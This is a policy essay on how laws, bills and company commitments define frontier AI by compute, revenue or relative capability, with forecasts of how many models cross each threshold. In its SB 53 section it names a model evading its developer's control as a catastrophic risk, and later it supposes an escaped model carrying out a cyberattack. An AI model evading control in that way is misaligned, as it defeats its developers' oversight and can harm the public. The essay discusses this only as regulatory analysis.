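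### The Child Poverty Act and "poverty plus a pound"

In 1999, Britain's Labour government promised to end child poverty within a generation and to halve it by 2010–11. Relative child poverty fell by about a third, from 3.4 million to 2.3 million children, but missed the target of 1.7 million.

Parliament nevertheless made the longer-term goal law in 2010, with support from all parties. The *Child Poverty Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) list four targets for the year from April 2020: relative low income, absolute low income, low income combined with material deprivation, and persistent poverty. The minister had a duty to meet all four. A recession that lowered median income might have made the relative target easier to meet, but it would have made the absolute target harder.

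By then critics were attacking the practice of measuring success by the number of people who cross a line. Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister in the new coalition government, wrote in November 2010 that "poverty plus a pound is not enough", according to *Redefining poverty?*. Left Foot Forward's *Good Society* says his colleague Iain Duncan Smith, the work and pensions secretary, used the phrase constantly.

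With £100 a week to spend, a government can lift a hundred families out of poverty if each is £1 below the poverty line, or one family that is £100 below it. A target based on the number of families in poverty rewards the first choice, even if the one family needs the money far more. The Centre for Social Justice called this a "cliff edge". It also objected that an arbitrary income line reveals little about the problems in people's lives.

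Defenders of Labour's record and of the Act replied that the critics had misread the law. HuffPost UK's *Ending Child Poverty or Re-defining It?* argues that there had always been more than one target, and that the targets covered more than income. It adds that since 1999 relative child poverty had fallen by 1.1 million children and absolute child poverty by two million. The fall in absolute poverty is the stronger evidence against the view that the gains came only from a favourable median. But both figures are headcounts, so they don't resolve the complaint about the extra pound.

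The combined target offered less protection than it seems to, because it counted only families that both had a low income and went without necessities. A pound that took a family over the income limit therefore removed it from this measure as well. A better remedy is to measure how far people are below the line. Whelan and colleagues did this for Ireland with an index that combines the share of people who are poor with their average shortfall. Between 1994 and 2001, the share of the population below 60 per cent of the median grew by about 40 per cent, but the index more than doubled. Under a target based on such an index, a pound counts the same whether a family is just below the line or far below it.

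Parliament repealed the targets on 16 May 2016, almost four years before the target year, so nobody found out whether four targets together would have been harder to meet with little effort than one. The law is now called the *Life Chances Act 2010*.

A frontier threshold similarly gives developers a reason to care about small differences near the line, but they gain by staying below it. If a rule applies only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, a developer can escape it by changing whichever of the two is easier to change.

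### Several lines, one legal consequence

Researchers in all three countries came to favour using several measures together. Layte and colleagues proposed putting rising real incomes and falling deprivation among poor people first, a fall in the number who are poor on an updated combined measure second, and a fall in the number below the relative line third. The IFS thought it sensible to watch both relative and absolute poverty, since reasonable people disagree about which matters more. Wimer, Johnson and Smeeding (2026), in *A Guide to Interpreting Recent Developments to Poverty Measures*, found little agreement among scholars on the best measure and thought people could learn a good deal from comparing measures. The Census Bureau now publishes the official and supplemental rates in one annual report.

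Publishing several poverty measures works well for statistics, but a benefits office has to decide whether each applicant qualifies. In the United States, simplified versions of the official poverty thresholds still help determine whether tens of millions of people can get health insurance or food assistance. Programs use them even though most poverty experts consider the official measure outdated and the government has published a better one alongside it for fifteen years. An AI regulator could likewise publish counts under several definitions of frontier AI and learn from the differences. The law would still have to specify which definition triggers legal duties, and that definition may be the hardest to change.

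Poverty figures cannot show which line is right. Irish pensioners could buy more in 2001 than in 1994 but were much further behind everyone else. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether poverty means having too little purchasing power or being unable to share in ordinary Irish life. Similarly, counts of frontier models cannot show whether an old model that drops below a relative line still needs safeguards.

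## What laws and commitments say counts as frontier

Since 2023, relative definitions of frontier AI have appeared mostly in texts that carry no penalties. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, contain one. Another comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Rijo (2026) quotes both in *Explaining frontier model*. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a third, with a limit of a year behind the best models.

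Legislatures have preferred to define frontier AI by a fixed amount of training compute. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and large developers that break it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the threshold federal law. Companies need a clearer definition in a law that can fine them than in a voluntary commitment.

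The European Union's AI Act is the main exception, since it is binding law whose central definition is relative. The table also includes the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and two American measures that are no longer in force.

| Text | Status | What it measures | Line | How the line changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | Overall capability | Above the best models of July 2023 | No rule |
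| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Revoked | Compute | 10^26 operations | Commerce Department could replace it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry definition | Benchmarks or risk tests | Better than all models widely deployed for 12 months | Moves with the models |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Capability | Matches or exceeds the most advanced | Moves with the models |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Law | Capability, presumed from compute | Matches or exceeds the most advanced; presumed above 10^25 | Capability part moves with the models; Commission can amend the number |
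| AI Diffusion rule, 2025 | Rescinded | Compute, and comparison with open models | Above 10^26 and above the best open-weight model | Comparison moves with the models |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Law | Compute; revenue for the fuller duties | 10^26; $500 million a year | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) and Illinois SB 315 | Law | As in California | As in California | Fixed number in the statute |
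| *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026 | Proposal | Benchmarks | No more than a year behind the best | Moves with the models |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Bill | Compute; revenue and spending for the fuller duties | 10^26; two higher tiers | An official may raise it but not lower it |

### How far behind the best a model may be

The Seoul commitments apply to general-purpose AI whose abilities equal or surpass those of "the most advanced models". If "the most advanced" means the single best model, this is a relative line with k = 1 in the notation used earlier, and a company whose newest model comes a close second has no frontier model. The plural "models" suggests a leading group, but the text doesn't specify the size of the group or the tests for belonging to it, so each company that signed has to decide both for itself.

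The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model more precisely, as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The Forum says this is intentionally broader than the current state of the art. Suppose the best model that has been widely deployed for a year scores 60 on a set of tests, and today's best scores 80. A new model that scores 65 meets the Forum's definition, but not the narrow reading of the Seoul text.

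*Frontier AI Auditing* would probably include the model at 65 too, because that model scores higher than last year's best. The two definitions can still disagree when a company doesn't release a strong model. If a laboratory had an unreleased model at 70 a year ago, the model at 65 is more than a year behind the state of the art, provided that unreleased models count towards it. The Forum doesn't count unreleased models, so its threshold is lower and more models qualify.

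This choice of reference population makes sense if the worry is unknown risks, because outsiders can find out what a model can do during a year of wide use but not while it stays inside the company. Under this definition, a model that is the best in the world on its release day stays in the category for at least a year, because no later rival can have been widely deployed for 12 months before then. It may stay much longer if better models are slow to arrive.

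The weak point of the Forum's definition is that it doesn't list which tests count. It accepts "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments," so a general-purpose model with ordinary scores on other tests could qualify by beating older models on a biology assessment. That is probably sensible for safety, but two careful companies could choose different tests and disagree about whether the same model is frontier.

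### Naming the models of one year

The commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 instead named models for comparison. Promises about particular models applied to generative models more powerful overall than any then available. The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of available models.

If "then available" refers to July 2023, the line is anchored. It is set by the ability of named models, so nobody has to calculate algorithmic efficiency to update it. The number of models above it can only grow. If the phrase refers instead to the day of each new release, the line is relative and very narrow, because a model has to beat everything already on the market. The list of names supports the first reading, though the companies gave the models only as examples.

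A definition that compares new models with a named model, such as GPT-4, is easy to understand and, for a while, easy to check, since anyone can run both models on the same questions. But companies retire old models, so a regulator that wanted to use such a definition for long would have to keep working copies of the named models, or at least a full record of their results.

### The 10^26 line in American law

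The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report large training runs and their safety tests to the government. The threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Center for Data Innovation notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time, and sees no strong technical basis for the figure.

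President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three state laws use its compute threshold, but SB 53 includes neither the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data nor the Commerce Department's power to replace the figure.

SB 53's compute threshold applies to foundation models and counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid it by switching from one to the other. The total also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore crosses the threshold if the developer adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, even if this happens after the first version is released.

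The law puts its duties on frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the technical specification. A company that begins a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. But a company that downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 is not one, even though the result is a frontier model. Nobody would then have to produce a transparency report for the modified version.

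New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. It also had a second condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. The AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier laws, and all three now use the same compute threshold.

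The purpose of SB 53 is partly relative. In its findings the legislature wrote that the law should "track the frontier" and spare smaller companies behind it. Yet the harms it lists are fixed. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

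- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might do any of these and still fall outside the definition. In another finding, legislators accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. For now, the law only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents with such models.

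One part of SB 53, its whistleblower rules, also covers models below the frontier threshold. The rules protect certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and define those risks in terms of foundation models in general. These employees are therefore protected when they warn about a smaller model, provided their employer has also trained a frontier model or started to.

### Revenue and spending as a second test

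Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular updates on risks from internal use. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

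The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up may raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it has many customers. Revenue can also come from a business unrelated to AI.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, adds spending on AI development as a criterion. It has the same 10^26 threshold and two higher tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the amounts are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it must also retain a licensed independent body to assess its safety measures.

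The two tests can classify the same company in opposite ways. A developer with $300 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would be large under the federal bill but not in California. The reverse is true of a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and only $500 million of AI spending over three years. The federal test better reflects the resources behind a model because it counts AI spending. But it also sets a minimum for revenue, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells almost nothing remains in the lowest tier.

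The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft from June 2026, set a revenue threshold even for the basic category of frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has no revenue threshold for that category. Any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must at least publish a transparency report and report incidents.

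### Capability bars that developers write

None of the three state laws uses a capability threshold to decide which models count as frontier. Capability thresholds apply at a later stage, and developers set them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The compute threshold determines which developers must do this.

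Several companies set capability thresholds before the law required them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Rijo reports that OpenAI classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology when it released the model in August 2025. These thresholds are absolute because they depend on what a model can do, not on how rival models perform.

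A company can easily update a threshold in its own framework, and it knows its model best. But it also has an interest in where the threshold is set. California tries to limit this problem by requiring companies to publish their frameworks and banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would go further and let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

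The laws also have to specify what a dangerous capability is compared with. California's law disregards risks from information that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion can cover information found in a textbook, but not information available only from another company's chatbot. The federal bill repeats the exclusion, yet its clause on weapons covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help available from a free open-weight model is publicly available, so its own model creates no such risk by giving the same help. If courts accepted that argument, the threshold would no longer be fixed and would rise as the best open-weight model improved.

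In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The White House later announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. There may be good security reasons to keep tests of dangerous abilities secret, but outsiders cannot check whether a model meets whatever standard the framework contains.

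### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and doesn't use the word "frontier". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which under Article 3(64) means that it is at least as capable as "the most advanced" general-purpose models. This is almost the Seoul wording, and it leaves the same uncertainty about how close to the best a model has to be.

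To make the definition usable, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold, and can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 if their capabilities or impact are equivalent.

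Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations that is clearly worse than the leading models. Under the EU AI Act, the company has to notify the Commission, but it can ask to be released from the extra duties. Another company has unusually good methods and matches the leading models with 8 × 10^24 operations. Its model is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it still meets the definition of them in Article 3(64). California's SB 53 would cover neither model, however capable, because both are below 10^26 operations. It would cover a weak model above that threshold, and the developer could not rebut the classification.

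The EU rule's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute mainly determines who has to produce the evidence. Above the threshold, the developer has to argue that its model is behind the most advanced models. Below it, the Commission has to find the model and show that it belongs in the category. This division is sensible because the developer holds most of the information. But the Commission's work will grow if ordinary developers begin to pass the threshold while the leaders move further ahead, because more developers will be able to argue plausibly that their models are behind.

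The rebuttal also has the main fault of relative definitions, since a model that is behind the best may still be able to cause a known harm. An authority concerned about such harms would want to know what the model can do before releasing the developer from its duties.

### A line set by the best open model

The AI Diffusion rule, an American export control from January 2025, combined a number with a comparison in another way. It restricted transferring the weights of powerful closed models abroad, as well as selling advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

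The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to those less powerful than the best open-weight model. If O(t) stands for that open model's level at time t, the line was roughly

x ≥ the larger of z and O(t)

This is a hybrid line, like those in the poverty debate. If a company published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and more training compute always meant a more powerful model, every closed model between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would become exempt from the control that day.

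This relative comparison has the clearest justification of any in these texts. The purpose was to keep an ability out of certain countries, which is futile once anyone there can download a model that has it. The relevant comparison is therefore with the best freely available model, not the best model overall. This reasoning doesn't apply to every duty. A rule about loss of control would have no reason to use O(t), because a cyberattack by a closed model that has escaped its developer's control does the same damage whether or not an equally capable open model exists.

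### Who may change the number

Article 51(3) lets the Commission, the EU's executive, amend the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The article mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission could raise the threshold to follow the largest training runs, or lower it because the same ability now takes less compute to reach.

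California tried several ways of updating its definition and ended with the most cautious one. Its first attempt at a frontier law was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version, *CA SB1047*, would have created a Frontier Model Division and required it to update the definition every year by regulation. A later version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have had an existing agency set compute thresholds from 2027. It also added a cost condition of $10 million, at average cloud prices, for fine-tuned models, and would have raised its dollar amounts every year with inflation.

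A cost threshold indexed to inflation allows more compute as compute gets cheaper, whereas one anchored to capability would allow less as algorithms improved. If the price of a unit of compute halves, $10 million buys twice as many operations, so a developer can do twice as much fine-tuning before it meets the condition. An index of consumer prices measures neither the price of compute nor the improvement in algorithms.

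SB 53 originally gave the state's Attorney General a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the removal of this power among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Department of Technology instead sends the legislature recommendations every year, and the compute threshold stays at 10^26 unless legislators pass another law to change it.

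The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the result. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which would give developers useful advance notice.

The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the line but not lower it, which is hard to reconcile with the standard it sets for choosing the level. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leaves out the rest, taking account of algorithmic efficiency. In the example used earlier, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability sixteenfold in three years. For a known harm, that is a reason to lower the line. Raising it would make sense if society had built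 better defences, or if the models just above the line had turned out to be harmless.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk obligations on developers, and its sponsors say it targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal definition would then be the only one that applies to these duties. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and it was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

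### California's criteria for a better definition

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update three definitions. The updates should make "frontier model" apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. These aims are relative, although the current thresholds are absolute.

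Limiting the definition to developers still at the frontier could have a large effect. At present, a company that has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer permanently, however far it later falls behind. Under the narrower definition, companies that had fallen behind would no longer have to report incidents involving their older models.

The department has to take five things into account:

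- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to align with a federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the definition will cover them, with earlier answers preferred;
- how complicated it is to decide whether a person or model is covered, with simpler rules preferred;
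- whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

A definition based on training compute can classify a model early, which one based on test scores cannot. Compute is also a fairly simple measure, although people disagree about which operations count. It is harder for outsiders to verify, because the developer holds the records of its chips and running times and outsiders mostly have to estimate. An independent laboratory can measure test scores once it has access to the model, though somebody has to choose and maintain the tests.

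A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would serve the stated aim best, but it would meet these criteria worst, because developers and anyone checking their compliance would need to know what competitors were training. The department could avoid much of this problem by calculating the threshold once a year from the best available estimates and publishing it as a plain number for runs that start the following year. Developers could then plan around a fixed figure that still followed the frontier. This would only work if the legislature regularly enacted a new number or restored the power it removed from the bill in 2025.

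None of the five criteria concerns danger. A definition could be early, simple, verifiable and in line with federal rules while missing most of the models able to cause the harms in the statute. The department can still consider that risk, because it must assess evidence relevant to the purposes of the law, but the criteria are little help in weighing a missed risk against a simpler rule. The federal bill's standard is better because it tests for catastrophic risk, but the power it grants is worse because it allows changes in only one direction.

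The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would connect the definition to the harms, but it would lose much of the early certainty that compute gives, unless compute remained as a first filter and capability tests decided the final classification. The EU's rule already has that structure, though its final test is how a model compares with others, not the danger it poses.

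California has not settled what counts as frontier. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies the rules should cover among the state's design choices. The California Department of Technology collected comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026. The state's tracking page for the resulting report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* (State of California), showed no filing in August. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a state report on AI safety in November, but that is a separate document from another agency.

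## How many models each definition catches over time

When an American executive order introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it, but forecasters expect dozens to be above it by the end of 2028. The number of models above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has already grown this way. According to *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), by the research institute Epoch AI, only two models had crossed it in 2017. There were five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus 94 that had probably crossed it but whose developers hadn't disclosed enough to confirm it.

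### Kumar and Manning's forecast

For their forecast, published in April 2025, Kumar and Manning started with Epoch's data on notable models (those that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, or mattered historically). They used releases from 2017 to 2023 to work out how developers had divided training compute between a few very large runs and many smaller ones. They then projected how much compute future training would use and split it among runs of different sizes.

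The number of models at each size is the total compute used for runs of that size divided by the compute used for one run. If developers use 10^27 FLOP in a year on runs of about 10^26 FLOP each, they produce about ten new models of that size. Nobody knows how fast compute will grow or how evenly developers will spread it, so the forecast covers a range of scenarios and gives intervals instead of single numbers.

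Kumar and Manning estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the same interval is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. A relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far gives a much steadier count, with a median of 14 to 16 models a year.

The totals for the fixed lines include every model that has ever crossed them, while the relative figure covers one year, so 165 and 15 are not directly comparable. Epoch had identified 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, so reaching 165 by the end of 2028 would take about 38 new models a year. At that rate, the fixed line would catch two or three times as many new models a year as the relative one.

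### Epoch's forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same database but starts from the largest training run. The size of that run depends on how much is spent on chips, how much computing power a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. Epoch then projects the number of notable models released each year and assumes that their sizes, as fractions of the largest run, will be distributed much like those of models from 2010 to 2024.

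In the median scenario the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models by 18 per cent a year. Two other scenarios show what would happen if investment stalled or boomed:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models within tenfold of the largest run, 2030 | Models above 10^26, start of 2027 | Models above 10^26, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
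| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch's median forecast reaches 80 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's does. By the end of 2028, Epoch's median would be around 150, at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. The two forecasts roughly agree, but the agreement is only weak evidence for either because both extrapolate from the same data.

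Epoch differs more from Kumar and Manning over the relative line. Its median growth rate of 11 per cent a year implies only six or seven models within tenfold of the largest run in 2025, less than half of their figure. Epoch also considers the historical trend weak, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 models to 56. The number of models above a tenth of the largest run has been fairly steady because few developers have kept up with the leader. Only a top-N rule guarantees a fixed number, and the count under a relative line would rise if many more developers kept up.

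To test the method, Epoch extrapolated from data up to 2022 and compared the results with the models developers released in 2024. Across the four highest thresholds, the predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. Errors of that size matter much more for a threshold that only a few models cross each year than for one that dozens cross.

### Missing models and undisclosed compute

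The database is most complete near the frontier, where a new model is usually notable as soon as it appears. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 counted as notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate. Epoch therefore warns that its forecast may be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP will be that far below the largest run by 2030, so the actual number of models above it could be several times the forecast of 235.

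Models that companies never reveal are missing. Others appear late because a small model may need years to collect enough citations to count as notable.

Developers also often keep their training compute secret. Epoch then estimates it from benchmark scores, using the relationship between compute and scores in models for which it knows both. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. The method tends to overestimate compute for developers with unusually efficient methods, because they get high scores from little compute. The count can therefore include too many models from secretive companies at the frontier and miss some from obscure companies behind it.

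The total also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a further-trained version of V3, as one model. Heim and Koessler warn that treating every fine-tuned version separately would be extremely burdensome and bring in many more developers. The European guidelines, as Epoch describes them, treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If a company made five modified versions of a base model, two of them above that threshold, Epoch would count one model and the European guidelines would count three, including the base model. Counting every version separately would give six.

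### The forecasts in late 2026

Epoch's list of models above 10^25 runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 publicly disclosed models. Epoch could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch labels the Opus 4 estimate speculative.

The number of models above 10^25 would have to grow from 33 by about 58 per cent a year to reach Kumar and Manning's median of 165. That looks feasible, because about as many models were above 10^23 in 2022, and that number doubled in each of the next two years.

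The median for 10^26 is harder to reach, because the count would have to rise from two to 81 in three and a half years, nearly tripling every year. There is a precedent for such growth, as the count above 10^25 rose from one in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to 33 a little over two years later.

But the largest known runs have grown more slowly since then than Epoch's median scenario assumed. In July 2026 the largest was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than Grok-3. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would have produced a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by early 2026. The slowdown may be partly because developers lost confidence in very large pre-training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that these doubts grew in 2025 after many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointing, but argues that the race to scale up isn't over.

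A shortage of chips is a less likely explanation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and ended 2025 with the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. One million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. This spending also covers experiments and serving users, so it can grow quickly while the largest training run stays about the same size.

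The best evidence on recent models came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some used far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the models would not exceed 10^26 FLOP if later training were counted.

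"Most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used fewer. If so, Nesov's earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series was at least three times too high.

Epoch's median of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 therefore looks too high, and the conservative figure of about 10 looks more plausible. Other developers keep their numbers secret, so outsiders can't confirm either figure. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 holds up better, because a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP still counts towards it.

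### Ten invented models

Suppose there are only ten models, which used 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 20 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how many models each definition covers, including any exactly at the threshold. Each change is applied separately to the original ten.

| Definition | Original ten | All use four times as much | Only the largest uses ten times as much | Twenty tiny models join |
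|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10^25 FLOP | 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| At least 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Within tenfold of the largest | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Top three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top tenth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

As in the earlier example of four training runs, general growth puts more models above the fixed thresholds, while growth by the leader alone pushes other models out of the relative group. Here the threshold for being within tenfold of the leader rises from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and five of the six models in that group drop out. The number of models in the top tenth triples when the reference population gains twenty models too small to interest any regulator. Such additions can be deliberate, or they can happen by accident when a database improves its coverage.

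Grok-3 had much the same effect as the invented leader. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run stood at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, based on Gemini Ultra, until Grok-3 raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in February 2025. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fell below the threshold on the same day, and only six of the 25 models on the list with numerical estimates are above it.

The count of six depends on the compute estimate for one training run, Grok-3's. Epoch AI considers even its most reliable records accurate only to within a factor of three. If Grok-3 really used a third of the estimated compute, 19 of the 25 models would be above the line. If it used three times the estimate, two would be. The number of models above 10^26 would not change in either case.

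### Stable count, membership and meaning

A definition has a stable count if it covers about the same number of models each year. It has stable membership if the models it covers stay covered, and stable meaning if being covered implies the same thing about a model in 2028 as in 2025. People who call a definition stable often mean only one of these.

A rule that covers the three largest models always covers three, but three larger models next year would replace all of them. Under a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a model that qualifies stays covered permanently, so the total keeps rising as new models cross it.

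The number of models a relative rule covers over time depends on its wording. Epoch's database labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. The label is permanent, although the amount of compute needed to earn it rises. Under a law written this way, a model would stay covered even after other models overtook it. The number of models with duties would then grow every year, as it would under a fixed compute threshold, unless the duties expired.

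A relative definition can cover the same number of models over time even as the compute needed to qualify changes. If the training compute of all ten hypothetical models quadruples, the within-tenfold rule still covers six, but the threshold rises from 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A new model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then be excluded, although a model trained with the same amount was included before.

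Algorithmic progress also changes the level of capability that a fixed compute threshold represents, though nobody can say accurately by how much. Epoch cites estimates of this progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At these rates, 10^25 FLOP would achieve as much after three years as 6 to 149 times that compute with the old methods.

An anchored line is meant to correct for this, but it catches many more models. If efficiency doubles every nine months, as in the earlier illustration, a line anchored at 10^25 at the start of 2026 will fall to about 6 × 10^23 by the end of 2028. Hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 by 2025, so the falling line could catch a very large number of additional models.

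### Should the number stay small?

One argument for a definition that catches a small, steady number of models is that regulators have limited staff. If an in-depth evaluation takes a team three months, four teams can evaluate 16 models a year, which is Kumar and Manning's median for the relative line. The fixed 10^25 line catches about 38 new models a year, and evaluating them would take nine or ten teams, with more needed in later years if the growth continued. Epoch concludes that a regulator using a fixed threshold must either expand its capacity or move the line.

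Covering few models also keeps the burden on developers that can afford it. If the threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, universities and small firms will eventually cross it with models far less capable than the best ones. Evaluators would then spend their time on these models, delaying their work on newer ones.

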